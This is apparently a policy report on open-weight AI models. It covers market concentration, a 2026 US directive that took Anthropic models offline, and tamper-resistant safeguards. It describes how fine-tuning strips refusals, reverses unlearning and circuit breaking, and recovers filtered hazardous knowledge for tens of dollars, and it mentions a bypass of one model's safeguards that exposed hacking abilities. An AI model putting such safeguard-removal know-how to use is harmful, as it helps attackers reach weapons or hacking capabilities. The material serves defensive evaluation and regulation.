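Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large suppliers more weight. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal suppliers scores 100. US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

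In a hypothetical market, four closed developers hold shares of 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%. A fifth developer then publishes the weights of a comparable model. Ten hosting companies of equal size use it to win 30% of the market together, taking customers from the four closed developers in proportion to their shares.

| Supplier | Share before (%) | Squared | Share after (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
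| Closed developer A | 40 | 1,600 | 28 | 784 |
| Closed developer B | 35 | 1,225 | 24.5 | 600.25 |
| Closed developer C | 15 | 225 | 10.5 | 110.25 |
| Closed developer D | 10 | 100 | 7 | 49 |
| Ten hosts of the open-weight model | 0 | 0 | 3 each | 90 |
| Index | | 3,150 | | About 1,634 |

The index falls by almost half, to below the 1,800 line for a highly concentrated market. But all ten hosts sell one developer's model. If the regulator counts by developer, the open-weight share is a single 30% block that contributes 900 points instead of 90, and the index is about 2,444, which is above that line.

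The 810-point difference comes from competition among hosts that depend on the same developer. They compete on price and reliability, and if one drops a customer, that customer can get the same model from nine others. But none of the hosts can make the model's successor, so if the developer stops publishing, they will have nothing new to sell and will lose customers as the model ages. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to prices this year, and the higher one to dependence over several years.

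In the same example, a ban would raise the index from 1,634 to roughly 2,400 to 3,150, depending largely on how much computing power the fifth developer had. If that developer kept its whole 30% as a closed service, the index would be 2,444. If it had too few chips to serve anyone and the customers went back to the other four, the index would return to 3,150.

A regulator can also count market shares by government instead of by company. Suppose the four closed developers are American and the fifth is Chinese. Before the release, the US government has authority over the entire market, which scores 10,000. Afterwards, authority is split 70 to 30 between the US and China, which scores 5,800. This overstates China's control over copies already downloaded, but it reflects a kind of dependence that the counts by company do not.

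The index measures sales but not the ability to supply. A downloadable model that nobody uses has a share of zero, yet it limits what the market leader can charge, because customers could switch to it. A regulator therefore also needs a list of firms that could offer the capability within, say, six months.

### Market shares and prices in 2026

Actual market shares are hard to measure, and many of the people who publish them have a commercial interest. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), written by an employee of the open-weight developer Reflection, reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that American enterprises use in production through APIs. If that is right, the index is at least 2,580 if the three have equal shares, and higher if they don't.

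Measured concentration can depend heavily on whether market share is based on tokens or spending. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway through which software developers reach many different models. Open-weight models carried 29% of the gateway's tokens but received under 4% of the spending, according to *Kimi*, published by the investment firm Wing VC. Anthropic carried 32% of the tokens and received 61% of the spending, so its tokens cost on average at least 13 times as much as those from open-weight models. In a concentration index that sums squared market shares, Anthropic alone adds 3,721 points if shares are based on spending and 1,024 if they are based on tokens.

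Spending shows who will have the revenue to build the next model. Token counts better approximate how much work people would have to move if open-weight models disappeared. The open-weight share of tokens had nearly tripled in two months, so a regulator would need current figures. Vercel's customers can also switch models more easily than a hospital or a bank could. Wing cites an estimate by another investor, Menlo Ventures, that closed models ran 89% of enterprise workloads at the end of 2025.

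Open weights appear to be much more widely used when measured by downloads. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Just Security cautions that downloads do not translate directly into products or revenue. Someone may download a model and never run it, or a company may serve a million customers from a single copy.

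A restriction would raise costs for anyone who had to switch to a more expensive model. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost, though CAISI's tests placed it about six months behind in general ability. At that ratio, an organisation spending $100,000 a year on GLM-5.2 would have to spend another $400,000 to do the same work, or do less. Firms selling closed models might also raise their prices once a cheap rival was gone.

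a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* cites research that moving from closed to open models would have cut average prices by over 70% in 2025 and saved customers $25 billion. a16z is a venture capital firm with a stake in the argument. The figure also raises the question of why customers left so much money on the table. They may have wanted something that the cheaper models lacked, or found it too difficult to switch. In the first case a restriction costs them less than the headline saving. In the second, the market is already less competitive than a list of suppliers suggests.

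A restriction would also affect new firms. Few can afford to train a frontier model, but adapting one often costs far less, as Chatham House noted in 2024, so small companies can enter the market that way. A publication ban closes that route unless closed developers sell fine-tuning on acceptable terms. Exemptions can also change firms' behaviour. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to model how the developer of a general model and the firm that fine-tunes it respond to the regulator's definition of "open-source". A regulator who counts today's entrants therefore also has to ask which of them would still publish, or still build on published weights, under the new rule.

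### Who could cut users off: the directive of June 2026

The risk of a cut-off is harder to quantify, but the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 shows how one can happen. Early that month, Anthropic offered its strongest model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to selected organisations, as Mythos Preview had. Fable 5 was for general use and had the same underlying abilities with more safeguards.

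On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and reach its hacking abilities. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users at short notice.

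Anthropic disputed the grounds. It had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known flaws, and it found that other public models could discover them without the technique. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, hardly any developer could release a new one. The government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

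The directive's legal basis was new. The Commerce Department regularly sends chip companies private letters of this kind about particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown, the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

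Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to work on the government's concerns.

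The practical damage was probably modest, because Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept running. But customers had no notice and no evidence to contest. The first to regain access were organisations the US government had approved, and a foreign company could do nothing to get that approval.

European leaders responded by calling for more technology of their own, and Canada's prime minister concluded that his country should build more and diversify its suppliers. The timing was awkward for Washington because in April the same Commerce Department had opened a programme to help American firms sell complete packages of AI technology abroad. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned then that the programme's success might depend on meeting foreign demands for AI sovereignty, broadly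 a country's control over the AI it relies on. Five days after the shutdown, researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on AI sovereignty. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes America's chance to shape how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking.

Many countries had already begun to hedge. CNAS keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its first edition counted 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's compilers. Few of these governments train a competitive model from scratch. In August, CNAS (2026) found that most model projects that disclose their starting point are fine-tuned from foreign open-weight models. Three-fifths of those foreign models are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. If the United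 States banned publishing weights, these projects would keep the copies they have but lose access to American successors.

For each important group of users, a regulator can ask who can stop the service, how much notice they must give, and how long a replacement would take. A software company that sends ordinary requests through an API may be able to switch in an afternoon. A ministry that has fine-tuned a model on the developer's servers usually cannot take that model with it, so it would have to start again with another supplier.

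### Do published weights spread power?

A downloaded copy protects its owner against the kind of order that Anthropic received. Any further protection depends partly on hardware. The Atlantic Council reports that new laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory can run models of about 120 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Stored at half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes, about the memory of eleven such laptops, and running the model would take more. Most people who want Kimi K3 will therefore rent it from a company with a data centre. They can choose between companies, so they need not depend on any single one, but they will still depend on the firms that own the chips.

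Those firms are not entirely free to offer Kimi K3 either. Its licence requires a company that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in a year, according to Willison (2026). This applies to every large cloud provider, so the hosts with the most chips need Moonshot's consent. Willison also found seven providers offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at the same price. Competition may have driven the price down to cost, or Moonshot's terms may be keeping it above cost. A regulator would have to see the agreements to know which, and until then it is safer to count suppliers by developer.

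The strongest open-weight models have also come from one country, China. The Atlantic Council finds that Chinese laboratories have led since 2025, though many national projects still use older American weights. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would trade one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares China's open-weight strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications, where the supplier gives something away, sells the products around it and ends up with customers who cannot easily leave.

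An American ban could make this worse. Just Security argues that it would do little to slow China and would steer developers worldwide towards Chinese models. In the invented market above, the ten hosts would remain, but the developer of the model they run would be beyond the regulator's reach.

A supplier of open models can also stop publishing them. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged other countries to seize the opportunity of open-source AI, but on 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of China's most advanced models, including weights. One threshold is two trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counted four Chinese models above it, including Kimi K3. Another threshold covers models that rank in the world's top ten on any of several measures, which could include almost any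 strong release. Exporters had to begin registering such transfers immediately, although Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) noted in November that the scope of the controls and the registration was unsettled.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, treated the draft as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open-weight models. Details of the plan suggest a milder change. The ministries promised simpler procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains that the plan exempts technology that is already public and was still a proposal on 3 December. Thorbecke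 concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not shutting off the supply but has made clear that it can.

The Chinese draft and the American directive would affect users in nearly opposite ways. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that access to certain Chinese services through websites and APIs would stay outside the controls, whereas the US directive cut off that kind of access. Published weights protect users well against a sudden cut-off but much less against falling behind. Someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, but may never receive its successor. Open-weight models now gain in months what used to take years, so a country relying on an old copy would soon be noticeably behind.

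### Do open weights discourage investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, argued that this kind of competition does harm in a post the day after Kimi K3's launch, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter spending on the data centres and chips that further progress requires. If such models dominated, he thought, private firms might no longer have a reason to build frontier models, and the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure, an outcome he called "full AI communism".

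Interconnects accepts the first half of the argument. A strong free model lowers the prices closed developers can charge, leaving them less profit to reinvest. Investors then expect lower profits and put in less money. Interconnects still welcomes the result because cheaper models would spread through the economy faster, a few laboratories would hold less power, and society would have longer to prepare for new capabilities. A regulator who worries about the pace of frontier development might agree with Ball about the effect but count it as a benefit.

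Stout (2026) gives a fuller rebuttal in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published by the International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre. Stout argues that it is normal for competition to turn rival products into commodities that are hard to tell apart. Linux, the free operating system, copied many functions of Windows and macOS without ending investment in software. It became the base for Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from what they built on top of it. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. If customers still pay for the best model, free substitutes are little threat, and if they stop paying, the best model was not worth its price.

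This contradiction is less clear than Stout suggests, because a lead can be valuable while it lasts but end before the developer recovers its costs. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until an open-weight model matches it. The developer makes $6 billion with a 12-month lead but loses $1 billion with a five-month lead. If it keeps half its margin for the other seven months of the year, because customers like the product or have built their systems around it, it makes $2.5 billion instead of losing money.

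The disagreement is over how much a developer can still charge once a free model has caught up. The evidence from 2026 supports Stout's view for now. Anthropic took 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway even though far cheaper models were available, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, when open-weight models were only months behind. But the number of tokens processed by open-weight models is growing rapidly, so this may change.

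Falling margins alone would not be enough to bring about Ball's second prediction, state provision. Linux shows that private firms will pay for something they give away, but the comparison is imperfect because many contributors can improve an operating system a little at a time, while somebody has to finance a large training run all at once. Moonshot has income from subscriptions, its API and potentially its agreements with large hosts. That income also weakens Stout's point that a laboratory giving away its weights probably could not recover the cost later. If he were right, it would be hard to accuse Chinese firms of selling below cost to destroy their rivals, but Moonshot's licence and the strategy that Sharma describes are both ways to recover the cost.

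### Whether closed firms want rules that protect them

Stout also objects that a ban would give a few American firms a "legally protected moat". This is the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Chatham House made a similar argument in 2024, observing that large AI companies were often the ones calling for restrictions on safety grounds and warning that licensing developers could concentrate development in those companies' hands. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes the reverse risk, that a handful of closed providers could first become powerful and then obtain policies that keep newcomers out.

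Others accuse the companies of doing this deliberately. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, said Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* argues that the makers of closed models use policy, as well as pricing and technology, to defend a privileged position. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* notes that leaders of closed labs describe their open competitors as inherently risky.

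The June directive is poor evidence that Anthropic successfully plotted to capture its regulator, because the regulator switched off the company's best product while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kahn quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing its models as dangerous in every press release. A firm's warnings might keep a rival's weights off the market, but a regulator can also use them to justify an order against the firm itself.

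The settlement that followed deserves more suspicion. According to Bove, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is, and on a shared plan for responding. Such a scale is needed and these companies know the subject well, but whoever writes it has a large say in which failures lead to a recall, and all four sell AI models or the computing power to run them.

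The supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July letter in favour of open weights, says customers want to avoid being locked into a single provider. Nvidia sells the chips these customers would need to run models themselves. These interests don't make either side wrong, because a company can profit from a rule that also prevents an epidemic.

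A regulator will learn more from the proposed rule than from its sponsors' motives. A testing requirement that costs $5 million is trivial for Anthropic but may be more than a university can afford. A rule meant to address danger should apply to closed services that are easy to trick as well as to published weights, and the evidence for it should come from testers whom neither side pays. When a proposal fails those checks, the regulator should count its effect on competition as a drawback of the restriction, even if everyone who asked for it was sincere.

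## Making model weights harder to misuse before release

If developers could publish a model that was useful for almost everything except serious harm, regulators would have less reason to restrict it, and fewer people would depend on the firms that keep their models closed. The protection would have to be in the weights, because most of a closed service's safeguards run on the developer's servers and aren't released with the weights. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released separate models that screen requests and answers. These help a business that wants to prevent harmful exchanges with its chatbot, but an attacker won't run them.

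Since further training can also remove a model's trained refusals, a regulator can't demand a model that nobody can misuse. Casper and colleagues argue that developers can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous. A regulator can still ask what the developer did to the weights, what resources an attacker would need to reverse it, and which legitimate uses it impaired.

Developers say little about what they do to make open-weight models harder to misuse. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, two of them in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported what its model could do after tampering. Other developers may have done this work without writing about it, but a regulator could not tell from their reports.

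### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Making a model harder to misuse is cheapest after training, because the developer doesn't have to retrain it from scratch. Unlearning methods fine-tune a finished model to do badly on one subject without getting worse at others. A common method, RMU, changes the model's internal activity, which is the set of numbers it computes as it processes text. RMU pushes those numbers towards a random pattern when the text concerns the unwanted subject, and otherwise keeps them as they were. A related method, circuit breaking, changes the activity that harmful text triggers so that it no longer resembles the original.

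These methods appear effective until somebody fine-tunes the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking on biology questions used as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Before any tampering, circuit breaking suppressed the right answers to multiple-choice questions slightly better than the other safeguards in the study. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on general text unrelated to biology, as a company might when adapting it for its own use, and the safeguard quickly stopped working.

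The new text was not about biology, so the model must have had the knowledge all along. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research to explain this: fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them in place. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with a different unlearning method, which trains the model to be as unsure as possible about the unwanted subject. A small amount of fine-tuning reversed most of the effect.

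### Practising the attack during training

Some researchers try to make models resistant to tampering by simulating attacks during training. They tamper with the model as an attacker would, measure how much of the unwanted ability returns, and adjust the weights so that the next attempt recovers less. TAR, a well-known method, takes a lot of computing and is delicate to run. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison for those reasons, and noted that in earlier tests it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. They instead tested a related technique that disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them. Adding this technique to circuit breaking helped against some hostile prompts, but overall circuit breaking performed about equally well with or without it.

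Researchers who propose such defences often report that they survive hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best have lasted only several hundred steps when tested by other teams. The gap is partly due to the different units, since one step can use many examples. At the 16 examples per step that O'Brien and colleagues used, 300 steps would be 4,800 examples. Even so, anyone with the equipment to run one step can run several hundred with little extra difficulty.

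Casper and colleagues see two reasons for the poor results. Each method prepares the model for only a narrow class of attacks, so a different attack may still succeed. The methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives a developer with competitors a reason not to use them.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

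Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material at all. The developer removes text on the subject before pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a model learns most of what it knows.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology, and about 92% of documents passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then selected which of the rest to discard. It used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The researchers also tried a blunter filter that discarded everything the word search flagged, 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

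They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models differed in what the filters had removed. When the researchers asked the biology questions without showing a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the biology knowledge, as it had after circuit breaking. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood.

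This is a large improvement over unlearning, but the computing would cost an attacker very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, and put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material. Experts spent over $200,000 making the collection of documents and questions used in the study. Truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble, though an attacker who already has it doesn't face that obstacle.

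In addition to filtering, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another AI model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then mixed the false versions into the later phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models guess well on the tests.

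### Later tests of filtering

Other teams have confirmed that filtering works selectively, although the size of the effect varies. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33% relative to random guessing, while useful abilities survived. However, Casper and colleagues cite a result in which the filtering applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers seldom say how much they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it, so outsiders can't tell why one attempt succeeds and another fails.

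Some of the variation may come from how much text developers remove at a time. A harmless article can contain one dangerous sentence, and discarding the whole article wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, theAI matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU.

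Rathi and Radford also tested a common objection, that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to decline medical questions. The token-filtered model declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents filtered out refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

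Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, tested specialised models that predict the properties of proteins. These models matter to regulators because they could help someone design a pathogen, and developers usually publish their weights. The team left viral proteins out of the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at most others. Further training then restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost at most $79 for the largest model. Most of the relevant data is public, so the scarcity that O'Brien and colleagues hope for gives little protection here.

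### Suppressing a subject throughout training

Even after filtering, a model can piece together some of a subject from the remaining text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with active suppression. They first remove medical documents from the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

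The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The first two columns of numbers show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at predicting correct answers. A developer would want a high figure for medicine and a low one for biology. The last column shows how much fine-tuning it took to restore the prediction of medical text to the unfiltered model's level.

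| Safeguard | Damage to medicine | Damage to biology | Fine-tuning to undo it (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 |

RMU did the most damage to the model's medical ability, but undoing it took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone. A regulator who tested the models only as published would have ranked RMU first. Suppression during training took 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone, an advantage that grew with model size from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters. It also did less damage to the model's ability in biology than RMU or token filtering.

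Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's training text. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model had lost its lead over the token-filtered one on medical questions. The method is promising mainly because it takes few extra resources to add, and because Glarou and Jaggi used a very simple form of suppression that others may improve.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

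Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer who also wants to serve those researchers would have to train a second model, which would be extremely expensive at the frontier. Roland and colleagues, from Anthropic and the research company AE Studio, propose training one model with removable parts, a method they call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

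GRAM adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Modules for other subjects stay switched off. Most specialist knowledge therefore ends up in the module for its subject. The developer can later delete the virology module and publish the rest of the model, or keep the module for approved laboratories.

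Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Producing five versions, one with none of the subjects and four with one subject each, took five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM. GRAM came close to the filtered models' performance, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. It resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning, but the fine-tuning used only about 500,000 tokens, and the researchers expect a more determined attacker to recover part of the removed knowledge.

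GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. This matters because, as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out, developers struggle to label training data accurately at scale. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, the filtered model predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The GRAM model did only as well as one that had completed 60%. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

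The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. The team did not test whether the separation survives post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models made of many specialised parts, called experts, and reports that hazardous knowledge did not leak back into the rest of the model during post-training. There are still no frontier-scale tests. In July 2026, Anthropic cited modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but it has also said that it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

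Modular training would reduce the conflict between preventing misuse and avoiding concentrated power, but not end it. The public would get most of the model, which is much better than none, but the developer would keep the complete version and decide which virologists may use it. Anyone who stole that version would have the whole model, whereas filtering the training data doesn't require a complete version to exist.

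### Where protection in the weights falls short

A model trained on data that leaves out a subject can still use information about that subject when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models the scientific abstract that contained each answer. The models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both supplied the abstracts and fine-tuned the models.

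How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. If a search engine supplies the answer, the model adds little to the risk. It may add more when the task requires combining many papers or spotting which of them are wrong. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that lacks knowledge of a field may be at the same disadvantage as a novice. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. The question will matter more as models do more of their own research.

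Hacking skills are harder to filter out of training data than facts about a particular virus. Those facts appear in a small share of documents, and a filter can find many of them, but an attack on software relies on skills that programmers use every day, such as reading code and working out why it fails. Removing those skills would ruin the model as a programming assistant, and defenders need them to repair flaws. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Roland and colleagues did include cybersecurity among their removable subjects, but they trained on research papers and measured how well the model predicted such text, not how well it could break into a network. These safeguards are therefore weakest against hacking, where tests of open-weight models have found the most danger.

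Filtering also does little to prevent behaviour that doesn't depend on precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from training data does not reliably stop a model from producing it, perhaps because writing toxic text takes no special expertise.

Even in biology, useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, every safeguard made the model worse at biology as well as medicine. Rathi and Radford's token filter made models slightly worse at biology but no worse at unrelated subjects. A filter aimed at a few pathogens might do less damage than one aimed at all of medicine, but it would still make the model less useful to people working on treatments for those pathogens. A regulator should ask for tests in neighbouring fields, since an average over all subjects can hide the loss.

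### Evidence that a safeguard will last

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that each developer decides for itself whether to publish, with no shared standard. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, but did not present tests like OpenAI's. A common standard would have to specify what counts as proof that a model is safe to release.

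The number of steps or tokens an attack takes isn't enough to measure how well a model resists tampering. O'Brien and colleagues needed hundreds of millions of tokens to attack their filtered models, while Glarou and Jaggi needed about 100,000 to undo document filtering in theirs. The models differed in size and training, and the two teams defined recovery differently, so a regulator couldn't use either number to predict how long a third model might withstand an attack.

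The attacker's total cost is a better measure because it includes data and skill as well as computing. Suppose computing costs $50 and assembling the data costs $200,000. If a new safeguard takes 20 times as much computing to undo, the total rises from $200,050 to $201,000, or less than half a percent. If the data is free, the same safeguard raises the cost from $50 to $1,000. Neither increase would stop the attacker OpenAI had in mind for gpt-oss, who had millions of dollars. Developers should therefore state which attackers a safeguard is meant to stop and whether those attackers could get the data.

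*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the absence of dangerous information from a model does not guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. The paper also shows that the advantage measured for *Deep Ignorance*'s filtered model can disappear under different test conditions. A certificate that the developer filtered its training data would therefore be accurate without establishing how hard the information would be to restore.

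Before accepting that a safeguard will last, a regulator could require the following:

1. Testers whom the developer did not choose attack the final weights, using methods of their own and a budget that matches the stated attacker. They should report the cheapest success, since an average would hide it.
2. The tests include harmless fine-tuning as well as hostile fine-tuning, because ordinary customers can break a safeguard by accident.
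3. The testers give the model documents and search tools, both before and after tampering.
4. The tests resemble the dangerous task. On the public quiz that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest of four answers scores 46%, so they had to discard many questions before the results meant much.
5. The developer reports what the safeguard cost in neighbouring subjects and publishes its failed attempts along with its successes.
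6. The approval has an expiry date for future releases, since computing gets cheaper and new data or methods may appear.

Filtering suppressed more of the unwanted ability in larger models in experiments by Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed proportionally less fine-tuning to recover the ability, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The largest model in any of these studies had 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. A regulator should treat the trend as a reason to fund larger experiments, not as evidence about a frontier model.

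As with tests for dangerous abilities, a failed attack does not prove that a model is safe. On present evidence, filtering and suppression can deter people with little money or skill, and may delay others who lack the data. But if the attackers of concern already have the data and can afford a few hundred dollars of computing, these methods would not justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous to release without them.

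## Choosing between open, staged and restricted release

If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, and no safeguard built into its weights will contain it for long, a regulator can still let many people use the model without letting everyone download it. It is harder to decide who gets access and who may later change the terms.

### The range of options

Release options differ both in how many people can use the model and in what those people can do with it, so they can't always be ranked by openness. A hosted service may have a hundred million users who never see the weights, while structured access may let fifty researchers study the weights on the developer's machines.

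| Form of release | Misuse | Concentration of power | Can the developer reverse it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights at once | Anyone can strip the safeguards from the first day | Lowest, though users still need chips and depend on the developer for the next model | No | The developer, once |
| Open weights after a delay | The same after the delay, but defenders have time to prepare | High during the delay, then low | Until the release date | Whoever sets the date |
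| Staged release | Grows as access widens | Falls as access widens | Until the weights are public | Whoever judges the evidence between stages |
| Download for approved users | Low unless one of them leaks or abuses a copy | Moderate, since approved users can work independently | Only in part, because copies remain | Whoever keeps the list |
| Structured access | Low, since the host can watch what users do | High | Yes | The developer, or a public body that approves users |
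| Hosted service | Depends on how well the safeguards hold | High, since customers cannot keep the model | Yes | The developer and the governments over it |
| Internal use only | Outsiders must steal the model first, but staff can misuse it | Highest | Yes | The company's executives |

A developer that lets approved users download a model gives up part of its control over it. The developer can remove a university from the approved list, but it can't be sure that the university has deleted its copy.

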